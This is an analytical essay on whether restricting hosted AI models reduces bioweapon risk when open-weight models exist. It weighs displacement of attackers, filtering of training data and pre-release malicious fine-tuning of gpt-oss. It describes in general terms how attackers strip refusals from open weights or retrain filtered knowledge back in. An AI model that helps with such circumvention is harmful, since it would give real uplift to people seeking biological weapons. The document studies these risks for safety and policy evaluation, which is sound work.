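An open model that answers everything could be more useful to an attacker than the filtered version of a more capable closed model. Mythos 5.2, for example, may be well ahead in biology, but the public can use only Fable 5.2, its filtered version.

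How much the exact lag matters depends on the model. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If open models trail by four to eight months in biology, they caught up with Opus 4 between September 2025 and January 2026. With the same lag, they would match Mythos 5.2 between March and July 2027.

### The displacement argument

If an attacker can get equally good help from an unrestricted model, restricting one product will lower the total risk very little. The attacker goes elsewhere, and legitimate users of the restricted product bear the cost. A simple model helps to separate the parts of this argument. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability:

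- p_A with help from the hosted product;
- p_B with help from the best unrestricted alternative;
- p_0 with no AI help.

Suppose also that the restriction works perfectly, and that a share d of the attackers it turns away never switch to the alternative and carry on without AI. The restriction then lowers the average chance of success by:

p_A − [d × p_0 + (1 − d) × p_B]

If an attacker's chance of success were 4% with the restricted model (p_A), 3% with the alternative (p_B) and 1% with neither (p_0), all invented values, the restriction would lower that chance by 1 percentage point if every attacker switched to the alternative. It would lower the average chance by 2 points if half switched and the rest used neither, and by 3 points if no alternative existed. The restriction has no effect only if the alternative is just as good and every attacker switches to it.

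Displacement does happen. In Anthropic's September cases, the relay platform turned to a competitor's model and the bird flu researcher to weaker Claude models.

#### Capability leads

The bird flu case also supports the main reply, that the alternative may be less helpful. If Anthropic was right that a stronger model would have helped much more, then p_B was well below p_A in the formula.

A lead of a few months over open models only delays an attacker who is willing to wait. Its value depends on what others do in that time, such as improving the screening of DNA orders or preparing vaccines. The lead matters most for novel weapons, where help from the very best models might determine whether an attacker succeeds. It matters least for the narrow 2025 filters meant to stop novices, because open models have had more than a year to catch up with the first model to use those filters.

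#### Added effort

An attacker who switches has to choose a model, find a computer that can run it and remove its refusals. Some people will give up, and nobody appears to have measured how many. The relay platform's operators kept going even after a ban, but they had technical skill and customers to serve. A lone novice might be easier to discourage. Even so, small models and ready-made copies without refusals will reduce the effort to a download, and d will fall as they improve.

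#### Detecting intent

The developer of a hosted service can also notice a suspicious user before they leave the service. If the chikungunya group had started with a downloaded model, no developer would have had a blocked request to investigate.

The formula leaves out this benefit, which may be the best reason to keep controls on a product whose answers are available elsewhere. But the benefit applies only to attackers who try the hosted service first, and publicity about filters and bans gives careful attackers a reason to avoid the service. Detection also depends on investigators, because filters alone can't identify intent.

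Another problem with the displacement argument is that if every developer accepts it, each can point to somebody else's unrestricted model and none restricts its own. Anthropic cited a similar collective-action problem when it weakened its policy. The argument is fairly persuasive for basic help with known weapons, which open models may already give, but the filters for that help can be narrow and hinder researchers little. It is much weaker for the most capable models, where the restrictions on researchers are heaviest and no equal alternative is available yet.

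### Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to build its safeguards into them. One method is to remove hazardous text from the training data, so that an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the hazardous information in the model, and an attacker who removes the refusals can get it.

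*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the main study of this method, argues that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Tamper resistance is the right thing to test, because an attacker may be able to restore the missing knowledge with further training. How much training that takes, and whether the attacker could afford it, matter more than how badly the model does on hazardous questions at release.

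Filtering a model's training data has limits as a safeguard, even when it is done well. An attacker can give the model a scientific paper or connect it to a search engine, and a model that reasons well may be able to use what it finds. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a trusted-access programme can't restore it for them alone. A developer that finds a gap in the filter after training can't easily fix it, because the material has already shaped the model's weights.

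Reflection AI filtered duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data out of Beam's training data, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms to future models, so Beam doesn't show whether such filters work. Meta credits data filtering, safety training and system-level guardrails for Muse Spark's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't separate their effects, and only the data filtering would be hard for someone with the weights to undo.

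### Testing the worst case before release

The other substitute is for the developer to attack the model before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

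It performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model released four months earlier that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological capability of open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations, another open model already scored at or near the level of the larger version of gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

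This is far more demanding than testing the model as it ships, and OpenAI had better training tools than nearly any attacker. But the result is only an estimate of the worst case. A specialist team with data that OpenAI lacked might have got more capability out of the model, and the evaluations could not measure what a person would achieve with it in a laboratory.

Other developers have relied more on comparison with other models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justified an open release by noting that the model scored at or below similar open models on chemical and biological tests. Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning because it assumed the attacker would not be an expert in language models. Meta's current framework is stricter and calls for training a model in the relevant domain before an open release, to estimate the upper limit of its abilities.

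Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam had the highest pathogen score of the 13 models, but by only 0.3 points, so the rating follows from that definition. The problem with the definition is that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each beat the previous best by two points, every developer could call its own increase immaterial, yet the best open model would end up 20 points higher. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also assessing whether gpt-oss could reach High, a threshold that doesn't change when another developer releases a model.

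Neither question takes into account that the gpt-oss weights will remain available while fine-tuning methods and the tools around the model improve. OpenAI could repeat its test every year, but it could not recall the weights if the model ever reached High.
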